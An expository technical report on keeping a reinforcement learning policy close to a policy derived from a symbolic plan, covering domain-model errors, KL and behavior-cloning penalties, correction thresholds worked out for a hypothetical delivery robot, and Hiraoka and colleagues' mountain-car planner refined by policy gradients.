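# Keeping a reinforcement learning policy close to a policy derived from a symbolic plan

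## From a symbolic plan to a penalty on the learning agent

Reinforcement learning and symbolic planning are two artificial intelligence methods for choosing a sequence of actions. A reinforcement learning agent starts without a description of its environment. It tries actions, collects a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that brought more of it. A symbolic planner takes a written description of the environment and computes a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. One way to combine them is to train the agent on reward and penalize it whenever its behavior departs from the plan. The written description is seldom complete, so some of the plan's steps are wrong. The size of the penalty then affects how closely the agent keeps to the plan and which of the plan's errors it can learn to avoid.

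### The learning problem and the planning problem

The usual formal setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment returns a reward r and a next state, whose probabilities depend only on s and a. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some point on, with a discount factor γ of at most 1 that shrinks the later ones:

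return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. The value V(s) is the expected return from s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking a in s and following the policy from then on. The advantage of a, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much more return a is expected to bring than the policy's average in s. Policy-gradient methods, a common family of learning algorithms, raise the probability of actions with positive advantage and lower the probability of the others. They need samples to estimate the advantage, so an action that the agent never tries gets no estimate.

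A planner has a different kind of access to the same sort of problem. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, rank the possibilities, from an agent that "only lives once" and has nothing but its own experience, through the resettable episodes common in reinforcement learning, up to structured access, where a compact description of every action is available. That description is the domain model. It lists the facts that can hold, such as in(robot, office), and the operators, which are actions with their preconditions and effects. A state is the set of facts that hold, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. Chen and colleagues give an operator for moving, which looks like this in PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard input format for planners):

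```
(:action move
  :parameters   (?x ?from ?to)
  :precondition (in ?x ?from)
  :effect       (and (in ?x ?to)
                     (not (in ?x ?from))))
```

If the robot is in the office, move(robot, office, storeroom) is applicable. The planner computes the next state by deleting in(robot, office) and adding in(robot, storeroom), leaving every other fact unchanged. Given an initial state and a goal, say in(parcel, lab), the planner searches for a sequence of operators in which each one is applicable when it is reached and the final state satisfies the goal. With two more operators for picking up and putting down, a plan would be to move to the storeroom, pick up the parcel, move to the lab and put the parcel down.

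Chen and colleagues connect the goals of planning to the rewards of reinforcement learning by treating goal states as terminal and the cost of each action as a negative reward. Without discounting, the plan with the lowest total cost then has the highest return, provided that the domain model is correct.

### Three errors in a domain model

The move operator above would send the robot into a locked storeroom because its only precondition concerns where the robot starts. A correct version would also require an open door. A missing precondition leads the planner to steps that cannot succeed, and the failure of such a step may not be enough to identify the right correction. Hwang and Won (2026), in *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution*, simulated two-stage devices in which a hidden rule over four yes-or-no settings decides whether each stage accepts an operation. In one device,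 after six observations of each rule, 20 candidate corrections still fitted the evidence for the first stage and nine for the second. Treating one of them as certain may only move the failure to a later step in the plan. Over 24 devices, splitting the weight between a language model's proposed correction and all the compatible ones reduced execution cost by 2.14 percent compared with committing to the proposal. The gain is small and the devices are synthetic, but the ambiguity matters more here because it means that repairing the domain model before training does not guarantee a correct plan.

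Sometimes the domain model also lacks the predicate that a precondition needs. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) describes a packing robot whose domain model has no predicate "not_fragile", so none of its operators can depend on fragility. The paper treats this as a separate problem, to be solved with a teacher's example plans. Editing preconditions will not help if the editor has to use the existing predicates. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026), for instance, prompts a language model to add or remove a single precondition or effect and forbids new predicates. A policy built from a model without the fragility predicate has to treat a glass and a brick alike because they produce the same symbolic state, while a learned policy with a camera can tell them apart.

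Planning researchers have a formal way to handle doubts that a modeler can list. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) gives each action possible preconditions and effects in addition to the certain ones. Each choice of which possibilities are real yields one complete model, so ten possibilities yield 2¹⁰ = 1,024 candidate models. According to *Heuristic Approaches for Goal Recognition in Incomplete Domain Models* (2018), most planners for incomplete models assume the most favorable case. They assume that possible preconditions need not hold and that possible additions always occur, and they ignore deletions. Plans found this way tend to include steps that fail.

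A domain model can also lack an operator. In *SPOTTER*, Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues (2020) built a grid world in which the agent has to unlock a door, but a ball stands in the way. Their domain model describes navigation in terms of objects, not grid cells. Going to an object requires that nothing block it, and no operator moves a ball aside, so the planner finds no plan, even though the agent's low-level actions are enough to move the ball. Their system uses reinforcement learning to reach states from which a plan exists, then adds what it learned to the domain model as a new operator. A missing operator can be much harder to notice if a longer route to the goal remains, because the planner returns that route and the plan works without the shortcut.

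Finally, the costs may be wrong or absent. In *On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans*, Morales, Pozanco and colleagues (2024) distinguish the dynamics of actions, which determine whether a plan is valid, from their costs, which determine how good it is. Their example is a navigation tool that has a correct road map but estimates driving time from distance. Every route it proposes reaches the destination, but some are slow. A plan's cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and a plan is optimal if no alternative costs less, so a wrong cost for one road can change which route appears optimal.

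These errors affect a learning agent in different ways. The agent loses time when it tries a step that does not work, and its reward reflects how slow a road actually is. If the model lacks an operator, the agent's returns give no evidence of the omission until the agent happens to try the missing action.

### From plan to policy

A penalty for leaving the plan compares the agent's policy with a reference that gives a probability for each of the agent's actions in each state it visits. A planner doesn't output these probabilities. Its operators are coarser than the agent's actions and its symbolic states are coarser than the agent's observations, so designers have to supply a way to translate observations into symbolic states and operators into actions. Sarathy and colleagues use a detector function that maps environment states to facts, and an executor for each operator, which is a small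 program of low-level actions such as turning and stepping forward. In *Creativity of AI*, Zhuo, Deng and colleagues (2021) use a function that maps the screen image in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* to facts such as atMiddleLadder and keyexist.

The simplest plan-derived reference policy follows a linear plan and gives probability 1 to the next operator. A plan of n steps covers n states. If a failed step or exploration takes the agent off that path, there is no next operator to compare its action with. SPOTTER checks after each operator whether the preconditions of the next one hold, and switches to learning if they do not. In the system of Zhuo and colleagues, the agent acts at random when the plan is empty or finished. A designer who wants a penalty in states the plan does not cover has to define a reference policy for them, and the neutral choice is the uniform distribution.

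Replanning closes most of the gap. The designer runs the planner again from whatever state the agent is in and takes the first operator of the new plan. This gives a policy with an entry for every state from which a plan exists, but it requires a planner call for each one. It also carries the domain model's errors into all those states. In the locked storeroom example, if the domain model ignores locks, the robot tries to enter and stays where it is. The planner then starts from the same symbolic state and returns the same step, so a robot that only followed this reference would push at the door forever. Where no plan exists, as at the start of the blocked-door puzzle, replanning provides no operator.

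Both constructions put all the probability on one action, even if another is nearly as good. A softer version scores every applicable operator and applies a softmax, which gives an operator with score w a probability proportional to exp(w/T). The temperature T sets how strongly the best score dominates. The score can be minus the cost of the lowest-cost plan that begins with the operator. For costs of 3, 4 and 6 and T = 1, the probabilities are about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. To avoid a full search for each operator, a designer can use a heuristic function, which planners already have for estimating the remaining cost to the goal. This method also ranks operators in states that the original plan never reached, though the ranking is only as good as the domain model's costs there. Some operators still get zero probability, since heuristics assign infinite cost to dead ends and exp(−∞) is 0.

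A designer can also derive the reference policy from rules, such as "if the robot is holding a key in front of a locked door, unlock the door." In each state, the policy divides most of the probability among the actions that at least one rule recommends, and the remainder among the other actions. Because a rule tests only a few facts about the state, it applies in many states that nobody enumerated, and in some of them the action it recommends is wrong. Where no rule applies, the designer again needs a default, such as the uniform distribution.

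A neural network can also learn to imitate a planner across many solved problems. Chen and colleagues describe ASNets, a framework in which a partly trained policy explores and a teacher planner replaces the reward function. Researchers test such policies on tasks absent from training, often with more objects. Training data can be quick to produce. Chen and colleagues cite experiments on a related kind of learning for planning that needed only a few dozen small tasks and a median of one second to generate the labels. The network produces action probabilities for every state, but in states unlike any in its training problems these are extrapolations, and the probabilities alone don't reveal this.

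### The penalty and the objective

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and its value depends on the order. Write π for the learned policy and π_ref for the reference policy. In a state s, the reverse KL is

KL(π || π_ref) = Σₐ π(a | s) log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) )

It averages the log ratio over the actions that the learned policy takes. The forward KL averages over the reference's actions instead:

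KL(π_ref || π) = Σₐ π_ref(a | s) log( π_ref(a | s) / π(a | s) )

The reverse and forward KL divergences are both zero when the policies agree. Suppose the reference policy assigns probability 0.9 to the plan's step and 0.1 to one alternative, while the learned policy assigns 0.5 to each. The reverse KL is then 0.51 and the forward KL is 0.37, using natural logarithms.

Behavior cloning trains a policy to copy recorded actions. As a penalty, it is −log π(a_plan | s), which is small when the learned policy gives the plan's action a high probability. If the reference policy recommends several actions, averaging the penalty over its action probabilities gives the forward KL divergence plus the reference policy's entropy. That entropy does not depend on π, so the behavior cloning and forward KL penalties have the same gradient. For a deterministic plan, the entropy is zero and the two penalties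 are equal.

The training objective is expected return minus β times the divergence:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − β D(sₜ) ) ]

D(s) is the chosen divergence in state s, and the expectation is over the states and actions that the learned policy produces. Tirumala, Noh and colleagues (2019) use the reverse KL and write α for β in *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL*. When β = 0, this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and as β grows, the policy approaches the reference, including its errors. For values in between, the best policy under the reverse KL is the reference reweighted toward high-value actions. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this result for a single decision. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses the same form, with a language model as the reference. Cloning penalties often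 take their states from recorded plans, in which case they do not directly penalize what the agent does in other states.

A deterministic plan gives probability 0 to every action but one, so the reverse KL divides by zero and the penalty is infinite for any policy that ever takes another action. No finite reward can compensate for this at any positive β, so the penalty acts as a hard restriction on which actions the policy can take. Smoothing avoids this by giving the plan's step probability 1 − ε and spreading a small probability ε over the other actions. The penalty for departing from the plan is then finite, but it depends on ε, so a value of β is hard to interpret unless ε is also given. With two actions and a learned policy that departs half the time, the divergence is 0.51 for ε = 0.1, 1.61 for ε = 0.01 and 2.76 for ε = 0.001.

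Cloning needs no smoothing, because the logarithm contains only the learned policy's own probability. If the plan is deterministic and the policy splits evenly between two actions, the cloning term is log 2, or about 0.69. The policy cannot drop the plan's step entirely, because the penalty grows without limit as the probability of that step approaches zero. If the cloning penalty applies outside the locked storeroom, the robot will keep trying the door occasionally, less often for smaller β. Under the reverse KL with ε = 0.01, it could stop trying the door altogether and incur a penalty of β log 100, about 4.6β, on each visit.

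A large penalty also limits exploration. The agent rarely departs from the plan-derived policy during training, so it may never try an action missing from the domain model, even if that action's advantage would have outweighed the penalty.

### Origins, and reasons for keeping to a plan

Tirumala and colleagues trace the KL-regularized objective to work by Todorov in 2007 and later papers by Kappen, Rawlik, Schulman and their co-authors. Todorov's version, as *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) explains, penalized the KL divergence between the environment's transitions with and without the controller, which made the problem convex and so efficient to solve. Later work instead penalizes the divergence between the agent's policy and a default policy, which is the behavior the agent should follow when reward does not drive it. Designers can fix the default policy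 in advance or train it along with the agent, as *Distill Knowledge in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Optimal-Transport Regularization* (2023) notes. If the default is uniform, the KL penalty is equivalent, up to a constant, to a bonus for randomness (entropy regularization). The benefits of this bonus include better exploration and robustness to errors in the model, but *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) considers a uniform default a less obvious choice when there are many actions, and looks for more informed defaults. A policy derived from a symbolic plan is one candidate for such a default.

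The most common reason to keep an agent close to a plan is to speed up learning. Sarathy and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning tends to need millions of episodes, and a good default reduces the behavior the agent has to search through. Zhuo and colleagues add that people can interpret a plan, and so can interpret an agent's behavior to the extent that it follows one. Designers may also have reviewed and approved the plan, for example after checking that the route avoids a restricted area, in which case any departure from it is unreviewed. But their approval relies on the same domain model as the plan, so an approved step may not work. If the probabilities are the same, the divergence is the same whether a robot gives up on the locked storeroom, where the approved step never worked, or cuts through the restricted area when the approved route did work.

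## A worked example: one wrong step in a plan

A delivery robot stands at a junction with a parcel for the lab. Its plan goes through corridor A, which the domain model lists as the faster route, but the model omits the crowd that fills A at midday. With the crowd, the trip takes four minutes through A and three through corridor B, so the robot still reaches the lab but takes a minute longer than necessary. The reward is −1 per minute, so Q(A) = −4 and Q(B) = −3, and B is better by Δ = 1. The plan-derived reference policy chooses A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε.

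The robot is hypothetical, and all its numbers are calculated from the formulas. The example also assumes that the agent already knows both values exactly, so it gives the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion. A limited number of trips may produce a very different policy.

### The best policy under the KL penalty

At a single junction, the objective is

J(π) = Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − β Σₐ π(a) ln( π(a) / π_ref(a) )

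where ln is the natural logarithm. A short proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) finds the maximum without calculus, by turning both terms into a single KL divergence. Define a new policy

π*(a) = π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/β) / Z, with Z = Σₐ π_ref(a) exp(Q(a)/β)

Solving this for Q(a) gives Q(a) = β ln( π*(a) / π_ref(a) ) + β ln Z. After substituting that into the objective, the reference terms cancel and what remains is

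J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π || π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the only best policy. It is the reference policy with each action's probability multiplied by exp(Q(a)/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1. The formula predates its use with plans or language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and that Ziebart derived the uniform-reference case for reinforcement learning in 2010.

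Rewriting the penalty makes the result easier to see. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the negative KL divergence into the entropy of the learned policy plus the average of ln π_ref(a). The agent therefore gets a bonus for randomness and loses β ln(1/π_ref(a)) of reward for each action it takes. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, it loses about 0.005 for corridor A and 0.30 for corridor B. The minute that B saves is worth more than the difference, so the robot should mostly take B.

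### How much better the other corridor has to be

Dividing π*(B) by π*(A) removes Z and leaves the odds of leaving the plan:

π*(B) / π*(A) = ( ε / (1 − ε) ) exp(Δ/β)

The robot prefers B when these odds exceed 1, that is, when

Δ > β ln( (1 − ε) / ε )

The right-hand side is the correction threshold. If a plan error reduces the reward by less than this, the trained agent still takes the plan's step more often than the better one. The inequality applies to whatever reward the agent receives, so a mistaken reward that exceeds the threshold would draw the robot off a correct plan in the same way.

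For Δ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the robot prefers B only if β is below 1/ln 19, or 0.34. For ε = 0.01 the limit is 1/ln 99, or 0.22. Smaller values of ε push it down further:

| ε | Gain needed at β = 0.1 | β must be below (Δ = 1) | Probability of A at β = 0.1, Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.09% |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.45% |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 4.3% |
| 0.0001 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 31% |
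| 0.000001 | 1.38 | 0.07 | 98% |

The limit on β falls slowly as ε shrinks, because it depends on the logarithm of ε, but at ε = 0 it reaches zero and no positive β allows the correction. Lowering β toward zero doesn't help either. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) points out that the optimum in that limit is the result of ordinary dynamic programming over only the actions to which the reference gives nonzero probability.

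Adding actions also raises the threshold if the designer splits the same ε among all the alternatives to the plan's step. With four alternatives and ε = 0.05, each gets a probability of 0.0125, and the gain needed at β = 0.1 rises from 0.29 to 0.43.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) studies the same odds for language models and emphasizes the case where two outputs have equal reward. Then Δ = 0, the exponential equals 1, and the learned policy keeps the reference's odds at every positive β. If corridors A and B were equally fast, the robot would take A on 19 trips out of 20 with ε = 0.05, however small β was. A high rate of following the plan may therefore mean only that leaving it would earn no more reward.

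Even above the threshold, the correction is never complete. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes a language model whose answers earn 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. If the reference answers correctly with probability q, the best policy's log-odds of answering correctly are ln(q/(1 − q)) + 1/β, which is the corridor formula with q = ε and Δ = 1. The paper proves that the best policy's probability of a correct answer stays below 1 for every positive β and decreases as β grows. For the robot at β = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, about one trip in 1,160 still goes through A.

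### The same choice under a cloning penalty

A behavior-cloning penalty replaces the KL term with −β ln π(A), since A is the only action in the plan. Write p for the probability of A. The objective is then

J(p) = Q(B) − pΔ + β ln p

A small increase in p lowers the return by Δ and the penalty by β/p, both per unit of probability. The two effects balance at p = β/Δ. If Δ is at most β, the reduction in the penalty is at least as large as the loss in return for every p up to 1, so the robot always follows the plan. If Δ is larger than β, the robot sometimes leaves the plan but still takes the wrong step with probability β/Δ.

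At β = 0.1 and Δ = 1, the robot takes corridor A on 10 percent of its trips under cloning, compared with 0.09 percent under the KL penalty with ε = 0.05. The ratio between the two grows with the size of the error. If corridor B saved two minutes, the robot would take A on 5 percent of trips under cloning and on about four trips in 100 million under the KL penalty. Under cloning, the agent still loses (β/Δ) × Δ = β in expected return on every error it corrects, whether the plan was wrong by one minute or by ten.

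The general solution for any reference policy appears in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020), which derives it in order to explain the search procedure of the game-playing program AlphaZero. With the report's symbols in place of the paper's λ for the penalty weight, it reads

π(a) = β π_ref(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. An action's value enters through a fraction here and through an exponential under the reverse KL, and that is why cloning drops a bad step so much more slowly.

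Smoothing hardly matters in this direction. For a smoothed reference with ε = 0.05, the closed form in *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* gives corridor A a probability of 9.4 percent, close to the 10 percent for the unsmoothed plan. Under the KL penalty, reducing ε from 0.05 to one in a million raises the probability of A from almost nothing to 98 percent. A designer who switches from cloning to a KL penalty and keeps a nearly deterministic reference could make a correctable error permanent.

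Under cloning, the robot prefers B when Δ exceeds 2β. Under the KL penalty with ε = 0.05, Δ must exceed 2.94β. The two thresholds are equal only at ε ≈ 0.12. For the usual small values of ε, the KL penalty therefore preserves small plan errors more than cloning does, but corrects large ones more thoroughly.

Some evidence suggests that the direction of the divergence matters in trained networks too, although the reference there is an earlier language model and not a plan. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment in which models learned mathematics and then general chat, with a penalty for drifting from their earlier behavior. On a scale where 100 is the mathematics score before chat training and 0 is the score after chat training without a penalty, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 26 under the reverse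 KL and 73 under the forward KL, which is the cloning direction. Its chat results were similar under both. This fits a forward penalty that discourages the model from dropping what the reference does. But the same penalty weight constrains a policy by different amounts in the two directions, as the corridors show, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of direction from that of strength.

### Corrections that take several steps

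Suppose corridor B passes two more junctions. The reference policy replans at each one, still with the wrong travel time, and directs the robot back to corridor A. To save the minute, the robot has to leave the plan three times in a row. Assume that the route through A also has three junctions, that there is no discounting, and that turning back halfway wastes so much time that such mixed routes are negligible.

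In the objective introduced earlier, the penalties add up over the episode. When actions have certain outcomes, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* gives the best achievable value as β times the logarithm of an average, taken over what the reference policy would do:

V = β ln E_ref[ exp(return/β) ]

This is the single-junction formula again, with whole routes in place of actions. The agent chooses each route with a probability proportional to the reference's probability for it times exp(return/β). The reference takes the route through A with probability (1 − ε)³ and the route through B with probability ε³. For k departures, the gain from the correction has to satisfy

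Δ > k β ln( (1 − ε) / ε )

At k = 3, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.88. A saving of one minute just exceeds it, and the robot takes the better route on about 76 percent of its trips, down from 99.9 percent when one departure was enough. With a fourth departure, the right-hand side rises to 1.18 and the share falls to 14 percent. Although the plan is wrong by one minute in every case, the error becomes harder to correct as the better route requires more departures from the plan, even if the extra steps add no time.

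The formula for routes requires that outcomes be certain. When outcomes depend on chance, Tirumala and colleagues use the same exponential form in each state, but the value of an action is an ordinary average over the possible next states. The agent can shift its own choices toward a good outcome, which incurs the penalty, but it can't change the probability that a door is open.

Implementation details can also remove the factor k. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) distinguish two ways of training a language model with a KL penalty. If the penalty for a whole text is part of its reward, the training signal for each token (a word or piece of a word) includes the divergence of every later token. If the algorithm instead applies the penalty separately at each token, the signal includes only that token's own divergence. They recommend the separate version for long reasoning tasks.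 For the robot, it would reduce the requirement at each turn into corridor B from 0.88 to 0.29, provided the agent has learned to complete the detour. Two programs with the same β, ε and reference could therefore differ in whether they correct the plan. In *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) use a numerical planner as the reference and let the penalty accumulate to the end of the episode, so the factor k applies to their objective.

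A designer can lower the cost of long corrections by changing the reference in states the plan did not foresee. Say the reference follows the plan at the first junction but is uniform once the robot is in corridor B. With two options at each of the remaining junctions, the reference now takes the route through B with probability ε × ½ × ½. The gain needed is

β ln( (1 − ε)³ / (ε/4) ) = 0.1 × ln 68.6 ≈ 0.42

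which is less than half of 0.88. Each further departure adds about 0.06 to the requirement, where the replanning reference adds 0.29. For a saving of one minute, the robot would accept a detour of up to 11 departures instead of three. If each junction had four options, the extra cost per step would be about 0.13, still well below 0.29.

The uniform reference also makes the detour easier to discover. An agent that starts training by acting like the replanning reference completes the route through B by chance about once in 8,000 trips, since 0.05³ = 1/8,000. If the reference is uniform after the first junction, the agent does so about once in 80. The closed-form optimum doesn't reflect this difference because it assumes the values of both routes are already known.

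Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found a related problem in simulated robots. Their reference policies were learned from expert demonstrations instead of a symbolic plan, and the actions were continuous. Each reference gave an average action and a variance, which measures how far actions may stray from that average. When the reference was a neural network, its variance collapsed in states far from the demonstrations. The network was therefore most certain where it had no data, and the KL penalty pulled the agent hard toward poor actions there. They argue that a minimum variance, which acts like smoothing, would keep the penalty from exploding but would still pull the agent toward those actions. They switched to a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, and learning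 became faster and more stable on locomotion and hand-manipulation tasks. A replanning reference with the same ε everywhere has the same flaw as the neural network, because it is as confident in corridor B as on the planned route.

This leniency has two drawbacks. A uniform reference gives no guidance where replanning would have given good advice, and the agent incurs a penalty of β ln 2, about 0.07, for firmly choosing the right one of two actions. A uniform reference also reduces the penalty for unwanted departures. If corridor B led through a restricted area, the designer would want the full penalty of 0.88, and probably a much larger one.

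### Several errors in one plan

With one junction, the robot earns more reward whenever it follows the plan less, but this isn't always true for a longer plan. Suppose the route has four junctions and the robot rejoins the planned route after each choice, so that correcting each error takes a single departure. At three junctions, the plan's choice is slower than the alternative by 15, 30 and 60 seconds (Δ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1). At the fourth, the plan's choice is faster by a minute.

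In the table below, plan fidelity is the expected number of plan steps, out of four, that the robot takes. Return is the expected minutes saved compared with following the plan exactly. An error counts as corrected if the robot takes the better corridor more often than the one in the plan. The KL columns use ε = 0.05, and the cloning columns use an unsmoothed plan.

| β | KL: plan fidelity | KL: return | KL: errors corrected | Cloning: plan fidelity | Cloning: return | Cloning: errors corrected |
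|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.11 | 1.72 | 3 | 1.35 | 1.60 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1.72 | 1.54 | 2 | 1.70 | 1.45 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 2.57 | 1.12 | 1 | 2.40 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 3.36 | 0.49 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3.67 | 0.20 | 0 | 3.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

A perfect policy would take one plan step and save 1.75 minutes. As β grows, both methods lose the corrections in order of size, beginning with the 15-second error. Plan fidelity alone is a poor guide to time saved. At β = 0.1 the two methods follow almost the same number of plan steps, but the KL policy saves more time while correcting fewer errors. It almost eliminates the two large errors and mostly leaves the small one alone. Cloning keeps 40 percent of the 15-second error, 20 percent of the 30-second one and 10 percent of the 60-second one.

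A departure from the plan also doesn't show that the policy is correcting an error. At β = 0.4, the KL policy skips an average of 0.64 plan steps per trip without correcting any error. Some of these skips are noise from smoothing, since the reference takes only 3.8 of the four steps on average. For very large β, the KL policy also settles at 3.8 steps, while the cloning policy takes all four.

A designer using the KL penalty would have to set β below 0.085 to correct the 15-second error. A penalty that weak would also allow any other single departure that gains 15 seconds or more, which might include a shortcut through a restricted area. The penalty does not depend on why a step is in the plan, so a designer who wants to keep one step and free another has to give them different reference probabilities or penalty weights.

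### Reporting β with ε and the reward scale

The correction threshold combines β and ε, but it isn't enough on its own to describe a run. The pairs β = 0.1 with ε = 0.05 and β = 0.064 with ε = 0.01 both give a threshold of 0.29. But the log-odds in favor of B are (Δ − threshold)/β, so for a one-minute error the first pair leaves 0.09 percent of the probability on corridor A and the second about 0.002 percent. The threshold determines where the agent changes its preference, while β determines how sharply it does so. Lowering β during training changes both, so a report should also give the schedule for β.

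A softmax reference has no single ε. If the planner's estimates make corridor A faster by δ minutes, a temperature T gives A reference odds of exp(δ/T), and the condition for preferring B becomes

Δ > βδ/T

This means that the larger the planner's estimated advantage for A, the larger B's true advantage must be to overcome it. If the planner estimates that A is one minute faster and T = 1, then at β = 0.1 a true advantage of six seconds is enough for B. If the estimate is ten minutes, B needs one minute. This scaling is sensible when the planner's large estimates are more reliable than its small ones. But a wrong travel time in the domain model can also produce a large estimate, and then the worst errors are the hardest to correct. For such a reference, T replaces ε among the numbers to report.

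The unit of reward also matters, because both closed forms depend on β only through its ratio to differences in value. If the designer counts the robot's time in seconds instead of minutes, Δ becomes 60, and β has to be 6 to have the effect that 0.1 had before. Leaving β at 0.1 would give a threshold of 0.29 seconds, and the plan would have almost no influence. Under the KL penalty such mistakes have large effects because, as GX-Chen and colleagues stress, linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability.

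Some algorithms rescale the reward on their own. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their mean reward and divides by their standard deviation. Applied to many trips from the first junction, with no other source of variation, the standard deviation would be Δ√(π(A)π(B)). The gap between the two corridors after rescaling is then

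1 / √( π(A) π(B) )

and Δ has dropped out. The gap is never less than 2, so with ε = 0.05 the robot would come to prefer B at any β below 2/ln 19, or 0.68, whether B saved a minute or a tenth of a second. In practice, other sources of variation enlarge the standard deviation, and a small saving then counts for less than a large one again. How much less depends on that variation, so the β and ε of a run that normalizes its rewards say little about which plan errors it can correct unless the spread of returns is known as well.

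## A hand-written planner refined by policy gradients (Hiraoka and colleagues, 2018)

The delivery robot in the worked example was given the value of each corridor in advance. Hiraoka, Onishi and colleagues (2018), in *Refining Manually-Designed Symbol Grounding and High-Level Planning by Policy Gradients*, built a system that has to learn such values by trial and error, while a penalty keeps it close to a hand-written planner. Their task is mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right. The engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car has to drive back and forth to gain speed.

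This is an early and fairly direct example of using a penalty to keep a policy close to a symbolic plan, because the starting policy comes from PDDL operators. Unlike a KL penalty, this penalty applies to the policy's parameters rather than its action probabilities.

The method is meant for decision support, for example in a supply chain or a hospital, where people have to understand the plan they act on and the plan has to lead to good outcomes. Hand-written planners are easy to understand but take a lot of work to get right. Hiraoka and colleagues hoped to do that work with reinforcement learning and use the penalty to keep the result readable.

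### The planner before learning

The domain model has four symbols for the car's position: at the bottom of the hills, on the right side hill, on the left side hill, and at the top of the right side hill. Each symbol stands for a range of positions. Three operators connect them, each with one symbol as its precondition and one as its effect. They lead from the bottom to the right side hill, then to the left side hill, and then to the top of the right side hill.

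A symbol grounding function translates the car's position, say −0.5, into the symbol "bottom of the hills". The high-level planner finds a plan from that symbol to the goal and outputs the next symbol in it, "on the right side hill". The grounding function then turns this symbol into a target position, 0.1, the middle of the symbol's range. A low-level controller picks accelerations by predicting where they will take the car, and it stops when the car reaches the target or after 20 actions. The system then repeats these steps from the car's new position.

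The car earns a reward of 100 for passing position 0.6. The paper gives the reward for every other step as −a, where a is the acceleration, between −1 and 1. Taken literally, this would reward the car for accelerating to the left. A patent application that covers the same task, *Associated Information Improvement Device, Associated Information Improvement Method, And Recording Medium* (Hiraoka and Onishi, 2020), gives −1 per step instead, which is more plausible.

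### From written rules to adjustable probabilities

Policy-gradient methods need a policy whose probabilities they can adjust, so Hiraoka and colleagues replaced each hand-written part with a probabilistic version. Each symbol has a normal distribution over positions, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of a symbol at a given position is proportional to the symbol's density there. When the planner outputs a symbol, the target position comes from that symbol's distribution.

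The high-level planner becomes a table of 16 weights, one for each pair of current and next symbols. A softmax turns the four weights for the current symbol into probabilities. Pairs that match a written operator start at −0.02, and all others start at −1.3. At the bottom of the hills, the written step therefore starts with a probability of about 55 percent, and each of the other three options, including staying put, starts with about 15 percent. This is equivalent to a plan-derived reference policy with very heavy smoothing (ε ≈ 0.45). Under a KL penalty toward these probabilities, the correction threshold from the worked example would be only 1.28β.

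The paper's text swaps the two starting weights, with −1.3 for the written operators. This looks like a mistake, since the paper's table of weights and the patent application both list −0.02 for them. With the text's values, the written step from the bottom would start as the least likely option, at 8.5 percent.

The learning algorithm is REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient methods. It samples decisions from the policy and changes the parameters θ by

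θ ← θ + α V ∇ log π(decision | state)

where α is the learning rate and V is the discounted return that followed the decision. A decision here is a choice of symbols and a target position, and it lasts for as many time steps as the controller needs.

### A penalty on parameters

The written knowledge enters the update as a prior, which is a probability distribution over the parameters themselves. Each mean and each planner weight has a normal prior centered on its starting value, with a standard deviation of 1. Hiraoka and colleagues multiply the policy by these priors. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, in which a parameter θᵢ with starting value θᵢ′ contributes, up to a constant,

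−½ (θᵢ − θᵢ′)²

The gradient of this term is −(θᵢ − θᵢ′), which pulls θᵢ toward its starting value θᵢ′ more strongly the further it has moved. A coefficient on the term has the same role as β. The standard deviations σ have a uniform prior, which does not pull them toward their starting values.

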